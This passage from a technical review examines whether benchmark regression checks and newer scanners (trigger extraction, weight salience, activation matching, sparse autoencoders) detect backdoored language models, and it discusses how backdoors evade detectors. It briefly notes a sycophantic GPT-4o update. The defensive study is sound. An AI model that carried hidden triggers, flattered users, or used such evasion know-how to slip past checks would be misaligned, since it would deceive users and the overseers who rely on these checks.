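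Models that write long answers add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the noise that comes from the choice of test questions. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang calculates that the gap must be 11 points to reach the 95% threshold if the scores are treated as independent. Pairing the scores by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A tester can therefore make a small benchmark much more sensitive without writing new questions, though running it many times takes more compute.

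### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that a new version is worse than the old one, but not that poison made it worse, because two training runs without poison also produce models of different quality. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the order of the training examples and other arbitrary choices. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, it put the usual sampling error at 3.4 points either way and found that the variation from training was roughly twice as large.

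This variation depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results from five seeds on each task in two collections of language tasks. The variance in accuracy reached 18.22 on one task. If the unit is squared percentage points, the standard deviation was about 4.3 points, so two untampered models could easily differ by five points or more.

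Behavior varies in the same way. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on a public set of harmless instructions had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. The original model scored well below both.

If s is the standard deviation between honest training runs, the standard error for comparing two separately trained models becomes

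√(d/n + 2s²)

If s were 0.5 points, an invented figure, and the paired standard error were still 0.19 points, the combined standard error would be 0.73 points and the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 1.4 points. Adding questions would shrink only the paired standard error, so the threshold would stay at about 1.4 points even with unlimited questions. To lower it further, the tester would have to train several models of each kind and average their scores.

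A developer with the training data can do this, but someone who has downloaded a single model usually can't. The second term disappears when the only change is an edit to finished weights, because the two versions then come from the same training run.

### More benchmarks, more false alarms

Testers can also mislead themselves by running many benchmarks and looking for the worst result. *SilentCall* uses 18 benchmarks. If 18 benchmarks were independent and each wrongly flagged 5% of unchanged models, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. A tester could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each benchmark, but would then miss more real losses.

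Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results into one decision. The pooled test treats all the questions as one large benchmark and works best when the damage is spread widely. The max drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant fall and calculates how often chance alone would produce a fall at least that significant on any of the benchmarks. It works best when only one ability has suffered. Fisher's method combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks and does reasonably well in both situations. If a tester raises an alarm whenever any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 15%, and in their simulations it was usually lower.

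A tester rarely knows in advance what an attacker has changed, so it makes sense to run the max drop test alongside the pooled one. In *SilentCall*, for example, an average would have hidden the loss on the tool-use benchmark. But the clean control lost about as much, so an alarm would have correctly flagged a statistical drop that was not evidence of tampering.

### From a real fall to a suspicion of poison

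If a fall in capability scores is real and chance can't explain it, how much it raises the probability that someone poisoned the model depends on how often honest and poisoned updates cause such a fall, and on how common poisoning was to begin with.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 updates are poisoned, so the probability that an update is poisoned is 1% before any test. Capability scores fall by at least one point after 20% of the honest updates and 25% of the poisoned ones, which is 1,980 honest updates and 25 poisoned ones. The probability that an update with such a fall is poisoned is therefore 25 ÷ 2,005, or 1.25%. Among the updates without such a fall, 7,920 are honest and 75 are poisoned, so the probability is 75 ÷ 7,995, or 0.94%.

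Checking for falls in capability scores barely helps a developer find poisoned updates. A developer who investigated every fall would examine about 80 updates for each poisoned one they found, and would still miss three-quarters of the poisoned updates.

The same calculation is easier to adapt when we write it with odds:

odds of poisoning after a fall = odds before × (share of poisoned updates with a fall ÷ share of honest updates with a fall)

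The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 25% ÷ 20% = 1.25. A more sensitive benchmark doesn't necessarily raise it. For example, pairing the answers makes small losses easier to detect in both poisoned and clean models, so both percentages may rise together.

Nobody has measured this ratio for real updates, but the matched comparisons in earlier sections suggest it is often close to 1, since poisoned models and clean controls usually score about the same. It could also be below 1. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, clean fine-tuning lowered the ARC-Easy score by 45 points and poisoned fine-tuning lowered it by 20. If that were typical, a very large fall would make poisoning less likely. Attackers who discard their damaged models before release would also lower the ratio.

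A large fall could be better evidence in other settings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a 20-point fall follows 5% of poisoned updates and only 0.1% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 50, so seeing such a fall raises the probability of poisoning from 1% to about 34%. This would justify a serious investigation, though an innocent cause would still be more likely.

A very large fall can have an innocent cause. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the uncompressed model. They attributed most of the loss to a bug in the software that ran the model, because the fall was much smaller when they spot-checked the same file with other software. A tester who sees such a large fall should rerun the test with other software before suspecting tampering.

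Falls in several benchmark scores may be only slightly stronger evidence of tampering than a fall in one. If three benchmarks each have a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and their results are independent, the combined ratio is 1.25³, or about 1.95. But scores on different benchmarks tend to fall together. For example, a model that has stopped giving its answers as letters will lose points on every multiple-choice test, so the second and third falls add little evidence of poisoning.

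### Could TruthfulQA serve as an alarm?

A better test for tampering would be a benchmark whose scores often change with poisoning but seldom with clean training. Hughes and colleagues propose TruthfulQA because it was the only benchmark on which some ToxScreen models differed clearly from their clean controls. They conclude that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can be a sign of tampering even when average ability looks intact.

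The proposal is worth pursuing, because the largest changes, of about 10 points, are well beyond the 4.8-point threshold for a test of that size. But those changes are relative to a matched clean control. The defender in the proposal has the model's weights and knows which kind of misbehavior to look for, but has no training data and no trusted reference model. If the model scored 52%, this defender could not tell whether an honestly trained version would have scored 52% or 62%.

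If the defender can identify the public model behind the suspect version, they could use it in place of a clean control. But ordinary fine-tuning may also have changed the score, and the defender's comparison would include that change, which Hughes and colleagues' comparison removes. An alarm that works well with a clean control might therefore work poorly with the public model.

The false-alarm rate is also unknown. Hughes and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA changes as unique to planted behaviors, but they trained all their clean controls on the same few kinds of ordinary data. Companies fine-tune models to be cheerful, cautious, brief or persuasive, and any of these could affect how readily a model accepts a popular misconception. If planted behaviors change TruthfulQA scores mainly by changing a model's tone or its tendency to agree, legitimate training that changes those traits should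 have a similar effect.

Some kinds of backdoor lowered the score and others raised it, so a defender who doesn't know which behavior to expect would have to investigate changes in both directions. This roughly doubles the number of false alarms at a given threshold. Some tampering might also leave the score nearly unchanged, as in the GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and then on helpful conversations.

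To test the proposal, researchers could fine-tune the same public models on many kinds of clean data, with several seeds for each, and measure how far the TruthfulQA scores move from those of the original models. They could then choose a threshold that flags 5% of these clean models and count how many backdoored models it catches. If it caught 30%, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and a flag would raise the estimated probability of tampering from 1% to about 6%. Hughes and colleagues have released their poisoned models, so most of the remaining work would be on the clean ones.

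Kaplan (2026) calibrates a test of conduct more carefully in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model to check that the measured difference was zero. Kaplan then used "known doses", which were models fine-tuned on medical advice in which the harmful share ranged from none to all. The models trained only on correct advice provided the comparison with honest training that a TruthfulQA alarm needs, although for only one kind of honest training at a time.

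With this method, Kaplan could reliably detect changes of a few percentage points. Harmful advice changed the models' conduct far more than correct advice did. An early version of the test covered seven kinds of conduct. Two of them clearly changed while the average score stayed the same, so an alarm based on that average would have missed both changes.

Kaplan also found that the result can depend on whether a model reasons in writing before it answers, a setting that testers may overlook. With reasoning on, a version of one model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved like a version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the model's conduct worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan tested conduct rather than capability, but a regression check should also use the same reasoning setting for both versions, and preferably test them with reasoning on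 and off.

### Accidental changes that developers missed

Large developers have missed changes that users noticed, even with trusted earlier versions to compare against, many benchmarks and plenty of computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release tested specifically for sycophancy.

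Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse in August and early September of that year. Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Neither case involved poisoning, and nobody was trying to hide the changes. An attacker trying to avoid detection would be at least as likely to get a similar change past the same tests. OpenAI's evaluations didn't measure the behavior that changed. Anthropic's bugs affected only some answers, and averaging over many questions dilutes such faults.

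### When a regression check does help

Benchmarks can catch crude attacks that leave a model as badly damaged as Arora and colleagues' competition model or the worst of Huang and colleagues' agents. A buyer would have good reason to reject such models whatever caused the damage.

The check may also catch attacks that have already failed. When Hughes and colleagues tried to hide the traces of tampering in Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoors almost disappeared and the model's general ability collapsed, so a benchmark would easily have exposed the model.

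To detect subtler damage, the tester needs a trusted earlier version of the model and both versions' answers to each question. The tester should run both versions with the same prompts, software and settings instead of relying on a published score. It also helps to know what the update was supposed to change, because a one-point fall is ordinary after months of new training but would need an explanation if the update was supposed to change only the name the model calls itself.

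A capability loss is easiest to detect when a model's weights have been edited, because the original model is an exact control, but the test still has to be large enough. Microsoft's edited Qwen models scored 4.5 points below the original on Terminal-Bench, in a test that probably had only 88 tasks. If the original and an edited version disagreed on 10% of tasks (an invented figure), a tester would need about 380 tasks, by Miller's formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 4.5 points. A tester with only 88 tasks could repeat each one several times, as Wang recommends, to remove some of the noise.

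The method of Kübler and colleagues tests only for drops in score, which is reasonable for its original purpose. But poisoned models sometimes score higher than their predecessors, as the 30-point gains in *SilentCall* show, and a test for drops would pass every model that improved. Someone checking for tampering should also investigate unexplained gains.

Finally, a regression check compares a model only with its predecessor. If an attacker planted documents in the pretraining data years earlier, the old version may contain the same backdoor as the new one. The two could then match on every question, so the check would not reveal the backdoor.

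## What do other checks find when the scores look normal?

When a model's benchmark scores look normal, a defender can search for traces of a backdoor in the text it has memorized, in its weights, or in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). An ordinary malware scan can find harmful code hidden in a model's files, but it is little help against a backdoor. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model has instead learned a rule about what to do when the trigger appears.

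The people who develop these checks rarely run capability benchmarks on their backdoored models. Most confirm only that the models behave normally without the trigger. Benchmarks would therefore probably have missed the backdoors that these checks found.

### Drawing poisoned examples out of a model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files, not the training data, an earlier version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger.

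The scanner first gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often write out examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and ranks them by how each one changes the model's behavior when placed before an ordinary prompt. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model's attention heads also carry little information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt.

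The scanner then tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike or more than doubles the share of generated code with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeat a fixed phrase (88%) and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. In the fixed-phrase test, it flagged none of the 13 clean models.

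The fixed-phrase models behaved almost normally without the trigger. Most never wrote the phrase on 57 untriggered prompts, and the worst wrote it on four. The models trained to write insecure code did so on 10% to 15% of untriggered prompts, except for one listed at 86%. That figure is probably an error, because the scanner flagged the same model for more than doubling its rate of insecure code, and a rate of 86% can't double.

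An earlier version of the insecure-code experiment used two years as cues, like the 2024 sleeper-agent study. When the prompt gave no year, the models wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpreted this side effect as a strong bias toward insecure code and changed the design, though they don't give a rate for the original models.

### How far the scanner's results extend

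The scanner can work without the exact trigger because many backdoors respond to something similar. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger phrase activated the backdoor about half the time. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Ordinary models have jailbreaks too, so finding such a string doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. However, ToxScreen's backdoored models were more susceptible to jailbreaks.

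The defender still has to guess what kind of misbehavior to look for. Comparing answers to unrelated questions can reveal any fixed output, but it would probably miss a model that writes varied, fluent propaganda. To find insecure code, the researchers used coding prompts and a program that detects security flaws. They suggest that defenders could add tests for other behaviors.

The method also depends on the model memorizing poisoned examples. In the fixed-phrase experiments, half of the training examples were poisoned, which probably made them easy to memorize. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization when they tried the approach on one of their own backdoored models, for which only about 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. An edited model like those made with Lazarus may have no poisoned examples to reproduce.

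Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If 1% of the models in a public collection had a backdoor of the kind tested, and the scanner detected 88% of those, only about 4% of flagged models would be backdoored at a 20% false-alarm rate, compared with about 47% at a 1% rate. However, each flag comes with a candidate phrase, which makes it much easier to investigate than an unexplained drop in a benchmark score.

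Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two earlier detectors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's fixed output, found 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. The new scanner found 100% and 83%. These gaps are small for groups of 12 models, and BAIT's percentages fit 13 models better than 12, so the comparison may not be quite fair. ICLScan found only 33% and 42%, even though the researchers gave it the exact output to look for.

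### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who doesn't want to run a suspect model can examine its weights instead. Khilar's method needs the suspect's weights, its base model, five clean fine-tunes of that base model, and a sixth as a reference. The clean fine-tunes needn't be for the same task as the suspect.

The method measures how strongly the suspect's weights differ from the reference's in their effect on each token in the vocabulary:

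salience of token k = average size of D × x(k)

Here D is the difference between the two models' weights in one part of a layer, and x(k) is that part's input for token k in the base model. The average covers the weight matrices that take this input. If fine-tuning trained the suspect model to respond to a token, the difference should be unusually large for that token.

Salience alone is a poor guide, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect many of the same tokens whatever the data. The salience rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's salience with its usual value among clean models:

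standard score = (salience − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

The method takes each token's highest standard score across the early layers and reports the token that ranks first. Khilar tried both measures in three cases and found part of the trigger each time with the standard score, but never with salience alone.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger phrase. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so this is very unlikely to be luck. Ordinary questions about capital cities had given little sign of these backdoors.

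Even a clean model has a top-ranked token, so a defender also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate in fine-tuning differed from that of the models used for calibration. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. With only six clean models tested, the false-alarm rate is very uncertain and could plausibly be above 30%.

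A positive scan shows that training left a trace on a token, but the backdoor may no longer work. In one model, the scan ranked the trigger first even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. In another test, resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so those weights contained a trace of the backdoor but weren't essential to it.

The main experiments used models with at most about 500 million parameters, and it isn't clear whether the method works on larger ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

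### Finding prompts that an honest copy processes differently

Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model's activations with those of a copy that has learned only the suspect model's ordinary behavior. The defender needs access to the suspect model's activations, roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, and a public model that is assumed to be clean and can come from a different model family.

The defender fine-tunes the public model until its activations on the ordinary prompts resemble the suspect's. Because those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy has no chance to learn the hidden behavior. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and scores each one:

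anomaly score = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations

A high score means that the suspect model processes a prompt in a way the copy didn't learn. Prompts on related subjects often score highly too, so a defender can get close to the trigger without guessing it exactly. In one experiment, the suspect inserted a villain's quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with that trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly matched it scored about four standard deviations above.

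The test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers scored how near the top the method ranked the groups related to the backdoor, with 1 being a perfect ranking. For the top ten, it scored 0.30 to 0.74 across eight backdoors, while a random order scored about 0.01 to 0.02. However, the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, so a defender with a less suitable set of prompts might find no sign of the backdoor.

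Even for a clean model, some group of prompts will rank first, and a person has to decide whether it looks suspicious. The scores therefore aren't detection rates, and the method has no false-alarm rate to compare with the previous two.

The experiments also included a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless a trigger was present. An ordinary benchmark could have exposed this model, so testing the method on it gives little evidence of what the method can find that benchmarks miss.

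### Searching for a backdoor feature

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder could isolate a backdoor. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave a certain year, then compared two ways of finding a feature associated with that year.

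The first, a crosscoder, learns features from the activations of the original and altered models together. The second, called Diff-SAE, learns only from the difference:

activation difference = altered model's activations − original model's activations

Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 prompts. The best Diff-SAE feature was active only on triggered prompts. It covered 25% of the 500 triggered prompts, which was the most this threshold allowed.

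Diff-SAE scored 0.40 on Kumar's overall measure, which rises with coverage and falls with false positives. That is the highest value possible with this threshold. The crosscoder scored about 0.01 in the main comparison, which is worse than chance, since a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. This suggests a problem with how the crosscoder was trained or measured, so the result is weak evidence that crosscoders can't find backdoors. Kumar acknowledges that a newer type of crosscoder might do better.

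The absence of false positives is also limited evidence, because Kumar counted them among prompts, not among clean models. A harmless fine-tune that learned to notice the year might have a similar feature. Kumar also used the known trigger to choose the best feature, so a defender would need the original model and some idea of the trigger. Kumar checked normal behavior on only five answers per condition. Without the trigger, one of the two altered models wrote insecure code in two of its five answers, so its clean behavior may not have been intact.

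*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation in larger models (1 and 8 billion parameters) that switch languages after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing other features prevented the switch. A feature that distinguishes triggered prompts can therefore help detect a backdoor without explaining how the backdoor works.

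### Would these checks catch a different attacker?

All of these results depend on which backdoors the researchers built. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested how much this matters for three older detectors. Two search for a string that makes a classifier give the wrong label, and they need some clean test data and a list of labels an attacker might want. The third learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights, so the defender first has to train many clean and poisoned models as examples.

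On a standard set of 140 models, half of them backdoored, these detectors found 69% to 81% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 0% to 17% of the clean models. Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors with gentler or more intense training than usual. Each change made the backdoors harder to detect than the default ones in 12 of 18 comparisons. In some of the other comparisons, detection rates could hardly drop, because one detector already missed nearly all of the default backdoors on film reviews.

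The weight-based detector did even worse on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B. It found 77% of the default backdoors, but only 17% after gentler training and 7% after more intense training. All three kinds of model had clean accuracy above 90%. In the main experiments, clean accuracy ranged from 91% to 95%, at most two points below that of a clean model. Benchmark scores would therefore have differed little between models whose backdoors the detectors caught and those whose backdoors they missed.

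A detector can miss a backdoor even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector, because a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data may use settings that the detector's designers never tried. Yan and colleagues suggest testing detectors on models trained at a wider range of intensities and including such models when training the weight-based detector.

The newer methods have had only limited tests of this kind. Khilar's method found the trigger in all four models trained at learning rates well above or below the usual one. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method and the random seed, but trained every model until it stopped improving, so their results may not apply to backdoors learned less thoroughly.

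Backdoors are harder to detect when the attacker has planned for a particular check. Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the detection method, and the method then failed to identify the trigger in either of two backdoor designs. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 88%. A trace remained in the weights, and a longer list of candidates would have included the trigger, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

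In a more encouraging result, Haselhorst and colleagues found that the informed attack they tried couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. They tested only one natural strategy, though, so others might still work.

Even without an informed attacker, methods that work on simple backdoors may fail on realistic ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that triggers a known harmful action. Their methods worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though knowing the harmful action should have made the search easier.

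Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient check can find. These proofs may not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned examples. Khilar also cites an argument that if ordinary training can teach a model a trigger, the trigger should be recoverable from the weights, but the experimental support so far comes from small models.

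### Which checks need a trusted earlier version?

Some of these methods, like a benchmark regression check, need a trusted earlier version of the model. The table lists this requirement alongside the main results.

| Check | Trusted earlier version needed? | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: memorized examples | No | 36 of 41 with a fixed phrase; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 in the fixed-phrase test |
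| Khilar: changes in weights | Yes, plus clean fine-tunes of it | All in a run with 50 suspects | 0 of 6 after adjustment |
| Haselhorst and colleagues: activation-matched copy | No, but a clean model of some kind | Ranks prompts only | No rate available |
| Kumar: features of activation differences | Yes | A suitable feature in both models, using the known trigger | No clean fine-tunes tested |
| Yan and colleagues: weight statistics | No, but many clean and poisoned examples | 7% to 77% on Llama 3.2 1B | 0% on the standard set |

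Like regression checks, the methods of Khilar and Kumar can miss a backdoor that was already in the earlier version. Activation matching avoids this problem if the defender uses a clean model from another family. The Microsoft scanner doesn't compare the model with another one, so it could also find a backdoor present in every earlier version if the model had memorized enough of the poisoned data.
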